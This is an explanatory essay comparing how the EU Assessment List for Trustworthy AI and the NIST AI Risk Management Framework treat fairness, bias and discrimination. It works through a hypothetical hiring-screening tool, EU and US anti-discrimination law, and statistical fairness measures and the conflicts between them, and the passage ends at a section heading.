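# Fairness in the EU Assessment List for Trustworthy AI and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

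## The two documents and how they work

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) are public documents that help organisations check whether an AI system deserves trust. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the ALTAI in July 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, published the AI RMF in January 2023. Both cover safety, security, privacy and transparency as well as fairness, and both ask organisations to look for discrimination and unfair bias and to deal with what they find. Neither document has legal force of its own, and neither contains a formula for fairness or a score that a system has to reach.

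### The EU Assessment List

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to help it prepare a European strategy for AI. The group's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives its size as 52 people, who came from civil society, universities and industry. Its first large product was a set of ethics guidelines. More than 500 comments came in on the draft of December 2018, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the finished text on 8 April 2019. There it describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and names seven requirements that a system should meet:

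- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions
- safety and technical reliability
- privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The guidelines ended with a trial version of the Assessment List, which organisations tested between 26 June and 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* adds that the expert group held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and ran two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents. The feedback concerned the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. In response, the group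 shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation, and distinguished more clearly between legal obligations and recommendations. It presented the final version on 17 July 2020, as a PDF and an interactive web tool.

An organisation receives a long series of questions about itself, grouped under the seven requirements. The group recommends that the organisation first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks the system against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), the first sample question for this assessment is whether the system might discriminate against people on any basis.

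Most of the questions begin with "Did you", and the verb that follows affects how much an organisation must have done to truthfully answer yes. *Accountability*, a reprint of the list's later parts, includes a question on whether the organisation considered a mechanism for involving the widest range of stakeholders in design and development. A company that briefly discussed such a mechanism and dropped the idea can truthfully answer yes. Other questions begin "did you establish" or "did you ensure", and a truthful yes to those requires more than discussion.

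The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* advises that a mixed team fill in the list: designers and developers, data scientists, procurement staff, the front-end staff who will work with the system, lawyers and managers. In the web version, answers to questions on a white background describe the system, answers to blue questions feed into recommendations, and red text marks where the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement. The tool then displays these self-ratings visually and lists the recommendations, and only the organisation sees the results. The group does not guarantee that a system which has gone through the list complies with the seven requirements. An organisation may leave out questions that are irrelevant to its system or add others that suit its sector.

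### The NIST framework

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on what the U.S. Code, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, calls a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. Congress wanted common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. It also barred NIST from using the framework to prescribe particular technology products or services. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

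NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is organised around risk, which combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be. The people who suffer those consequences need not be users of the system. The framework's first part describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which for NIST includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that does not do its job cannot be made trustworthy in other ways. It expects the characteristics to conflict at times. For instance, methods that protect privacy can make a system less accurate where data are sparse, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness.

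In the second part, the Core, NIST divides risk management into four functions, each function into categories, and the categories into 72 numbered subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | One of them, in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk across the whole organisation | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks (GOVERN 2.3) |
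| MAP | Works out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it may affect | 18 | The organisation determines and records how much risk it will tolerate (MAP 1.5) |
| MEASURE | Tests the system and tracks the risks found under MAP | 22 | The organisation records its test sets and metrics (MEASURE 2.1) |
| MANAGE | Decides what to do about the risks | 13 | The organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead (MANAGE 1.1) |

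The GOVERN function applies across the other three, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Most organisations would start with GOVERN, go on to MAP and then to MEASURE or MANAGE, and revisit the functions as circumstances change. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lets them choose which subcategories to use and, once governance is in place, take the other functions in a different order. The Commission calls the Assessment List a checklist, but NIST says the actions in its Core are not one.

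Two other kinds of document, the Playbook and profiles, add detail to the framework. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for every subcategory, and organisations may use "as many – or as few" as suit them. According to NIST's *Playbook FAQ*, the suggestions are specific but "not too granular", so that they do not become prescriptions. A profile adapts the functions and subcategories to one setting. An organisation can write one profile of how it handles AI risk now and another of how it wants to handle it, then plan its work around the gaps between them. NIST mentions a hiring profile as a possible example but supplies no template for one. The profiles announced on the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency is now revising, concern generative AI (July 2024) and critical infrastructure (a concept note of April 2026).

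### A tool that screens job applicants

Both documents apply to nearly every kind of AI system. One example is a tool for screening job applications that a company builds and sells to employers. The company is the developer, and an employer that runs the tool on its own applicants is the deployer. The applicants are the subjects. The tool affects them, but they never operate it, and some may not know it exists. NIST warns that the developer's ways of measuring risk may not match the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose them.

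The tool is a classifier, a program that puts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, here "invite to interview" and "reject". To build it, the developer collects past applications and a record of how each person performed, such as a manager's rating after the first year. The program finds patterns in the applications that tend to go with good ratings. It then scores each new applicant, and the employer invites those who score above a cut-off.

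Such a tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is selecting somebody who would do the job badly, and a false negative is rejecting somebody who would have done it well. ("Positive" means only that the tool selected the person.) A false positive wastes an interview and may lead the employer to make a bad hire. A false negative takes away an applicant's chance of a job, and it usually goes unnoticed because people who aren't hired never get a first-year rating. With the same tool, the employer can reduce one kind of error only by risking more of the other. For example, a lower cut-off lets through more of the good applicants but also more of the unsuitable ones.

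The developer does not directly observe who "would have done it well". It has managers' ratings instead, and managers can be wrong or prejudiced. NIST's list of risks specific to AI includes the general problem that the "ground truth", the correct answer against which a tester checks a system, may be unavailable or may not exist.

Overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether the tool treats people fairly. The glossary in *Accountability* informally defines accuracy as the fraction of predictions that a model got right. That fraction combines the two kinds of error and does not show who is affected by them. A tool could be right about most applicants and still make most of its mistakes by turning away capable women. NIST's passage on accuracy goes a little further. It recommends looking at the rates of false positives and false negatives, and allows for separate results for different segments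 of the data.

The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. Even if an application form leaves these out, other details, such as a gap in employment or membership of a particular club, can carry much of the same information. A program that looks for patterns will use these details if they help it predict the ratings.

### What "require" means when nobody has to comply

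The expert group's seven "requirements" are conditions that a system should meet before anyone calls it trustworthy, but no authority obliges a company to seek that label. A company that ignores the list, or answers no to every question in it, has not broken any rule set by the expert group. The same is true of the AI RMF. An organisation can promise a customer in a contract that it will follow one of the documents, and a few laws refer to them, but the obligation then comes from the contract or the law.

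Within these limits, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI and the AI Risk Management Framework make different kinds of demands, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the tool rejects an applicant who suspects bias and wants to report it.

The Assessment List includes a question about whether the organisation has established a process for third parties, including subjects, to report potential biases. "No" is a complete and honest answer. The question serves its purpose if it makes the team notice that the process is missing.

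In the AI RMF, the corresponding demand is an *outcome*, a description of how things stand once the organisation has done its part. Under MEASURE 3.3, NIST describes an organisation that has set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against a system's results, and that uses this feedback in evaluating the system. A company has to put these processes in place to meet the outcome, and considering them is not enough. But the company decides how to set them up and how well they work, so a web form that somebody reads once a year might be sufficient on a generous reading.

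A *suggested action* is one possible step towards an outcome. In the Playbook, for example, NIST suggests that organisations set up ways to detect and track errors, incidents and negative impacts. A company that achieves the outcome another way does not need to follow the suggestion.

Unlike all of these, a *legal duty* binds the employer whether or not anybody there has heard of the Assessment List or the AI RMF. Employers in the EU and the United States may not discriminate against applicants because of their sex, and an applicant who suspects discrimination can go to a court or a public authority, which will decide by its own standards. Some suggestions point to legal duties. For example, NIST suggests in the Playbook that organisations keep aware of the legal requirements for their sector. Ignoring that advice is not illegal, but it makes it easier to break the law. Completing a voluntary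 exercise does not fulfil a legal duty either. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces a 2019 passage in which the expert group wrote that compliance with its trial list "is not evidence of legal compliance".

Neither the Assessment List's questions nor the AI RMF's outcomes come with a pass mark, and this is deliberate. NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgment. Where no law or established guideline supplies a tolerance, the organisation should define a reasonable one. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risk, which says that if severe harm is already occurring, or significant harm is imminent, development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. For the hiring tool, the developer and the employer would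 have to judge whether a gap between men and women amounted to harm that serious.

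## What each document means by fairness, bias and discrimination

The developer's definition of "unfair" determines whether a gap between men and women counts as harm. The expert group and NIST both describe fairness broadly and bias more precisely, and use "discrimination" without defining it. Equal-treatment statutes in the EU and the United States, by contrast, contain little about bias in a technical sense but define discrimination precisely enough for a court to decide whether an employer has committed it.

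### Fairness and bias in the Assessment List

The Assessment List's fifth requirement is *Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness*. The expert group's glossary describes fairness as a family of ideas that includes equity, impartiality, egalitarianism, non-discrimination and justice. Substantive fairness is an ideal of equal treatment "between individuals or between groups of individuals", and procedural fairness is the ability to seek and obtain relief when somebody violates a person's rights and freedoms.

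The substantive half of the definition calls for equal treatment between individuals or between groups, and the two can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer invites everyone who scores at least 70. Fifty men and thirty women reach that score. The employer has treated individuals equally, since they all faced the same cut-off, but men as a group have done much better than women. To invite forty of each, the employer would have to raise the cut-off for men and lower it for women, and some men would then lose their places to women with lower scores. Either policy fits the definition, because the expert group does not rank the two kinds of equal treatment.

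The procedural side of fairness is easier to apply. Even if an employer's hiring tool passes every statistical test, the employer falls short if an applicant whose rights it has violated has no way to complain. The glossary has a related entry on "redress by design", which means designing a system from the start with ways to find and correct wrong decisions, including those it makes when working perfectly.

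The expert group defines AI bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that make a computer system's results unfair, for example by giving an arbitrary group of users an advantage over the rest. A glitch that loses a single application would not qualify, because it does not repeat. The definition does not depend on intent. Bias can come from pre-existing cultural, social or institutional expectations, from technical limits in the system's design, or from use in settings or by audiences that the designers did not consider.

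This definition has two problems. First, it depends on the word "unfair", so the developer has to go back to the entry on fairness. That entry refers to non-discrimination, which has no entry in the glossary. The second problem is the word "errors". If managers have underrated women for years, a tool that predicts their ratings perfectly makes no errors that the developer can detect. The developer could therefore honestly report finding no AI bias in a tool that passes on the managers' prejudice.

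The fifth requirement also covers conduct that has little to do with inequality between groups. The expert group mentions companies that deliberately exploit consumers' biases, and unfair competition such as collusion to align prices.

### Fairness and bias in the NIST framework

NIST discusses fairness in section 3.7 of the AI RMF, "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which reproduces the section, says that fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, which organisations address by dealing with problems such as harmful bias and discrimination. This description gives no condition that a system must meet to be fair.

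NIST does not explain how equality differs from equity. People commonly use "equality" to mean treating everyone the same and "equity" to mean allowing for different starting points. In that sense, giving all job applicants the same timed test is equality, while giving a dyslexic applicant extra time is equity.

NIST may remove the word "equity" from section 3.7 of its *AI RMF 1.0*. NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the framework. A very similar phrase appears in the GOVERN function, in a category about the workforce. Section 3.7 uses "equity" on its own, so it is unclear whether the instruction applies there.

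NIST writes that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application. For example, hiring a relative may seem natural in a family bakery but corrupt in a tax office. NIST recommends that organisations recognise and consider such differences. It does not conclude that all standards are equally good, but it offers no way to choose between two that conflict.

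The NIST AI Risk Management Framework states that a system may still be unfair after its developer has reduced harmful bias. For example, its predictions may be "somewhat balanced across demographic groups" while people with disabilities cannot use it, or while the digital divide (unequal access to devices and the internet) affects who benefits from it. Such a system can also make existing disparities worse.

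The EU Assessment List includes a right to redress in its account of fairness, while the NIST framework discusses redress under accountability and transparency. If a rejected applicant has no way to appeal, that is a fairness problem under the EU list but an accountability problem under the NIST framework.

### NIST's three categories of bias

The framework's account of bias comes from a longer NIST study. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) begins with the statistical meaning of bias, which is a systematic distortion that does not balance out over many results as random error does. It also quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines bias as the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. A bias in this statistical sense can exist without harming anyone.

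NIST considers the statistical meaning of bias too narrow for the risks of AI. It also says that organisations tend to look for technical fixes, such as better datasets, and overlook the institutions and people around the system. It therefore sorts AI bias into three categories: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. Each can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

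*Systemic bias* comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. The majority may just be following existing rules. For example, a company might give its best assignments to staff who can stay late. Parents of small children, more often the mothers, get duller work and then lower ratings. A hiring tool trained on those ratings would predict that people like them will perform worse. Systemic bias also includes infrastructure that people with disabilities cannot use because nobody designed it for them.

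*Computational and statistical bias* often arises because a sample does not represent the population. The hiring tool's records cover only people the company hired. If only a dozen of them had foreign degrees, the tool has very little data on how such applicants perform, and its scores for them may be badly wrong. Oversimplified models, incorrect data and careless data cleaning can have similar effects.

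*Human-cognitive bias* is systematic error in how people think, including how they interpret a system's output. For example, a recruiter may read an ambiguous reference as lukewarm if the application has a score of 48, but as warm if the score is 85. Psychologists call this anchoring. Schwartz and colleagues warn that such biases are usually unconscious, and that being aware of them does not ensure that people can control them.

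The categories call for different remedies. Collecting more records of employees with foreign degrees would help with the statistical bias, but collecting more ratings from the same managers would only reproduce the systemic bias more precisely. Neither step would stop the recruiter from anchoring on the score. The expert group's three routes by which bias enters a system only partly match NIST's categories. Pre-existing expectations resemble systemic bias and technical limits resemble computational and statistical bias, but the expert group's third route concerns use in an unforeseen setting, while NIST's third category concerns human judgment.

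Schwartz and colleagues add that some bias is deliberate and useful. An online shop's recommendations, for instance, favour what a customer already likes. They also hold that nobody can eliminate the risk of bias in an AI system. Both points help explain NIST's heading, in which the bias is "harmful" and the organisation "manages" it. The expert group's definition of AI bias already includes an unfair outcome, so under that definition "harmful AI bias" would be nearly redundant.

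### Discrimination in EU and US law

EU equality directives distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* occurs when somebody treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. An employer discriminates directly if its hiring tool subtracts points from applicants because they are women. The claimant does not have to show a hostile motive, and the employer cannot justify the subtraction by proving that it made the predictions more accurate. The directives allow narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, and wider ones for age.

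*Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can objectively justify it. To do so, the employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Suppose the tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, and women have more such gaps because they more often leave work to care for children. The employer would have to show what purpose the penalty has, that the penalty serves that purpose, and that a milder criterion would not achieve it.

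The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Schwartz and colleagues summarise *disparate treatment* as a decision that treats an individual less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact* as a neutral policy or practice that disproportionately harms a group based on a protected characteristic. Disparate treatment usually requires intent, unlike disparate impact and direct discrimination in the EU.

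The short definition of disparate impact omits the employer's defence, which often settles the case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative. The test remains in the statute, although federal agencies have recently cut back their enforcement of it.

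US courts also have no single way to establish that a disparity exists. They often look at statistical significance, which indicates how likely a gap of that size would be to arise by chance. According to Schwartz and colleagues, federal appeals courts disagree on whether the claimant must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

Disability law covers harms to individuals that a comparison of groups can miss. Schwartz and colleagues explain that claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern *screen out*, in which a person loses a job opportunity because a disability led to a poor result on an assessment. A tool could select disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same rate and still screen out a woman whose tremor slows her typing. An employer may also have to change its procedures so that a particular person can apply, which lawyers call a reasonable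 accommodation. EU law contains a similar duty, limited by the burden on the employer.

### An attempt at shared definitions

European and American officials have tried to agree on a common vocabulary. A small group of experts wrote the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The group included Andrea Renda, who had co-led the drafting of the Assessment List, and Reva Schwartz, the first author of NIST's study of bias.

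The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council experts define bias as an AI system's "differential treatment of different groups". A system can be biased in this sense without making any error, which is impossible under the EU High-Level Expert Group's definition. Harmful bias is bias with negative impacts, such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes. The Council experts define discrimination as differential treatment of individuals based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion. They write that it can also result from using a system that, because of its context, does not treat all groups equally.

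This last definition is wider and looser than the legal ones because it has no closed list of characteristics and leaves no room for justification. The experts do not claim to restate the law. In the first edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council stated that it did not aim to harmonise the two legal systems completely. The experts added or amended 37 terms in the second edition, but fairness was not one of them.

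### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about a tool that subtracts points from women's scores. They come apart in less obvious cases.

| Case | Assessment List | AI RMF | EU employment law | US employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates are balanced, but a blind applicant cannot use the tool | Unfair, through lack of accessibility | Unfair despite the balance; systemic bias | Probably indirect discrimination or a breach of the duty to accommodate | Probably screen out or a failure to accommodate |
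| The tool marks down people who apply with a certain web browser | AI bias | Harmful bias | Lawful, unless the browser stands in for a protected characteristic | The same |
| Every score is five points too high, and the ranking stays the same | No AI bias | Statistical bias, but not harmful | No discrimination | No discrimination |
| A language test that the job needs lowers one ethnic group's selection rate | Probably no AI bias; fairness open | Fairness open | No discrimination if objectively justified | Lawful if job-related and necessary, unless the employer refuses a less harmful alternative |

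In the first case, the application form does not work with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, and a blind applicant gives up halfway. The developer's figures cover only completed applications, so they leave her out and can look excellent as a result. NIST comes close to describing this case when it warns that balanced predictions do not make an inaccessible system fair. The expert group also covers it, since it puts accessibility under the same requirement as fairness and wants people to be able to use AI products regardless of their abilities. Its definition of AI bias fits less well, because the tool never scored her and so made no wrong prediction about her. In court, she could claim that the employer failed to accommodate her without showing a statistical gap. She would mainly need to show that the form shut her out and that the employer could reasonably have offered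 another way to apply.

The browser case is the reverse, with a clear disadvantage but no protected group. Suppose the company's past star employees happened to prefer one browser, and the tool learned to reward it. Users of other browsers would lose points for something irrelevant to the work. They are an "arbitrary group" of the kind the expert group describes, and NIST's concern with harm to individuals and groups isn't limited to a list of protected characteristics, but the legislation is. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who said his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The court found no general ban on obesity discrimination in EU employment law, but said obesity can amount to a disability if it limits a person's working life in the long term. Protected characteristics also vary from place to place. Michigan, for example,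 forbids employers to discriminate by weight, but most US states do not. The law could still cover a browser penalty indirectly if, say, older applicants used the penalized browser far more often than younger ones.

In the third case the tool overrates everyone by the same amount, and the employer interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores, so the error does not change who gets an interview. A statistician would still call the tool biased, as would Schwartz and colleagues, who define statistical bias as systematic inaccuracy. The expert group would not, because no unfair outcome follows, and the transatlantic definition does not apply because the tool treats all groups alike. But if the employer instead interviewed everyone who scored above 70, the extra five points would let in applicants who should have fallen short. A developer who sells the tool to both kinds of employer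 cannot tell from the scores alone whether the bias is harmless.

In the last case, a call centre needs staff who speak the local language, and the tool includes a language test. Of 100 majority applicants, 60 pass, compared with 30 of 100 applicants from an ethnic minority, which is half the majority's rate. US federal guidelines, as Schwartz and colleagues quote them, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer would have to defend the test. It probably could if the test measured what callers need. Requiring a native accent would be much harder to defend, in both the EU and the United States.

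If the employer succeeds, an EU court would find no indirect discrimination, and a US court would find no unlawful disparate impact. Under the transatlantic experts' wording, the test could still count as discrimination, because in its context it does not treat all groups equally. The test makes no systematic error about who speaks the language, so it falls outside the expert group's definition of AI bias. Its fairness depends on whether the developer compares individuals or groups. A lawful test can still worsen an existing disparity, and NIST says this can make a system unfair even after its developer has dealt with harmful bias.

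## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

To test a hiring tool for unfairness, a developer has to turn a broad idea such as "equal treatment between groups" into a formula. Researchers have proposed dozens, each reflecting a complaint that a reasonable person might make. But when two groups differ in the share of members who are qualified, a tool usually cannot satisfy all the formulas at once.

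### The hiring example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. Each group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, which is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. The tool's true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified applicants it selects, is 0.8 in both groups. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants it selects, is 0.2 in both.

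| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 160 |
| All selected | 500 | 320 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 0.8 | 0.5 |

### Five ways to compare groups

*Demographic parity* holds if the tool selects the same share of each group:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

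The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the tool selects an applicant, given that the applicant belongs to group A. The tool fails this test because the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.32. The test reflects the complaint that one group gets too few of the interviews. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the measure statistical parity and considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions. The measure is also easy to calculate because the developer does not need to know who is qualified.

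That convenience is also a weakness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that an employer could choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and still achieve demographic parity. This can happen without malice if the tool has little data on the second group. The paper also objects that the measure rules out a perfect tool whenever base rates differ. In this example, a perfect tool would select 500 people from A and 200 from B. The second objection will not persuade somebody who thinks that B's low base rate itself results from unfair treatment, for example in access to training.

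*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed, compares only qualified applicants:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

This measure addresses the complaint of a capable applicant who has a worse chance than equally capable people in another group. The tool passes because both rates are 0.8.

*Equalized odds* requires equal opportunity and adds the same condition for unqualified applicants:

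P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

Another complaint is that the employer selects a larger share of one group's weak candidates. The tool passes this test too, with a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. According to Hardt and colleagues, equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data on every group, because a tool that works well only for the majority will not satisfy it.

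*Predictive parity* starts from the people the tool has selected and asks how many of them are qualified:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A rejected applicant from A could complain that a larger share of the people the tool selects from B are unqualified. Qualified people from B have a grievance too, since an employer who notices the difference may distrust all the tool's selections from their group.

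*Calibration* applies to scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. For every score s,

P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B)

Without calibration, the same score means different things for different groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that an employer then has an incentive to treat two people with equal scores differently. Their version of calibration is stricter and requires scores to be true probabilities, so 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 must be qualified.

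A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone selected has a score of 0.9 or 0.6, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If 80 of every 100 people selected from group A scored 0.9, then 84 of the 100 are qualified on average (72 plus 12). If only 20 of every 100 selected from group B scored 0.9, the figure is 66 (18 plus 48). The figures differ because the groups have different mixes of scores above the cut-off.

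### Individual fairness

All five measures compare averages, so none of them protects a particular applicant from an arbitrary decision. Individual fairness, an idea of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that Hardt's paper discusses, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In symbols,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much two applicants differ in ways relevant to the job, M(x) gives applicant x's chances of each outcome, and D is how much the two applicants' chances differ. Their chances may not differ by more than d(x, y).

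A rejected applicant might complain, "She has the same qualifications as me, and she got an interview." Assessing that complaint requires d, a measure of how similar two applicants are. Somebody has to decide whether five years' experience and a diploma is close to two years' experience and a degree, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find. If the developer uses past managers' ratings to decide who is similar, any prejudice in the ratings becomes part of the measure.

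### The four-fifths rule

The US four-fifths rule is a rougher version of demographic parity. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

selection ratio = P(selected | B) / P(selected | A)

The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, codified by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, below the threshold of 0.8, so the tool does not meet the rule even though it satisfies equalized odds.

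The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and could be due to chance. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Federal agencies usually look at the whole selection process first. If that shows no adverse impact, they do not normally examine each step, so they might miss a screening tool with a low ratio if later interviews made up the difference.

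An employer that selects 90% of men and 75% of women passes the rule with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. An employer can also pass without helping anybody. In the example, it could randomly drop 100 of the 500 people selected from group A. The selection rates would then be 0.40 for group A and 0.32 for group B, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and group B would get no more interviews than before.

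The rule may soon cease to be federal guidance. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review noted that the agency's earlier announcement of the plan did not itself change the law.

### Why the measures conflict

The tool in the example satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity and demographic parity because the base rates differ. Chouldechova derives this result from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier.

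Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly selects TPR × p × N of them and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing wrong selections by correct ones gives

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

By the definition of PPV, the same ratio is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives the identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. If the developer instead makes PPV and TPR the same in both groups, the last two factors are equal, but p / (1 − p) is still 1 for A and 0.25 for B. The false positive rates must then differ by a factor of four, so equalized odds fails.

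To raise B's PPV to 0.8 while still selecting 160 qualified people, the tool can select only 40 unqualified ones. B's false positive rate then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and its selection rate falls from 0.32 to 0.20. The selection ratio drops to 0.40, half the four-fifths threshold. The developer could not achieve this just by raising B's cut-off, because that would also exclude some qualified people. The developer would need a tool that better distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants in B.

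Demographic parity here means selecting 500 people from B, and at least 300 of them will be unqualified because B has only 200 qualified applicants. The last column below shows the best possible result.

| Results for group B (group A stays at TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2, PPV 0.8) | Equalized odds | Predictive parity, same TPR | Demographic parity, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 320 | 200 | 500 |
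| TPR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| PPV | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Selection ratio | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict in general. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. That gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

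The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At the usual cut-offs, both sides' figures were correct. With those base rates, if PPV and TPR were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

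The identity does not establish which inequality matters more. A false positive can mean a stricter penalty for a defendant, but it means an undeserved interview for a job applicant. Unequal false positive rates therefore seem much more serious in COMPAS than in the hiring tool, whose errors most harm the qualified applicants it rejects. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

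Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores. Their two "balance" conditions require that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. A scoring system can meet both conditions and their strict form of calibration only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

In the hiring example, suppose that qualified applicants have an average score of y and unqualified applicants an average score of x, in both groups. If scores are true probabilities, a group's average score equals the share of its applicants who are qualified. For group A that means 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 1 − y. For group B, 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so x = (1 − y) / 4. Both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant must score 0.

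When base rates are equal, a developer can always meet the theorem's conditions by giving everybody the same score, though an employer would learn nothing from it. Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception because it concerns only selections. A tool that never selects an unqualified person has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates. If its true positive rates are also equal, it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it misses some qualified applicants. The theorem does not allow this exception unless the tool's low scores are perfect too. The theorem also applies to human judgment, so replacing the tool with a recruiter who estimates probabilities would not avoid the conflict.

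### How much a tolerance helps

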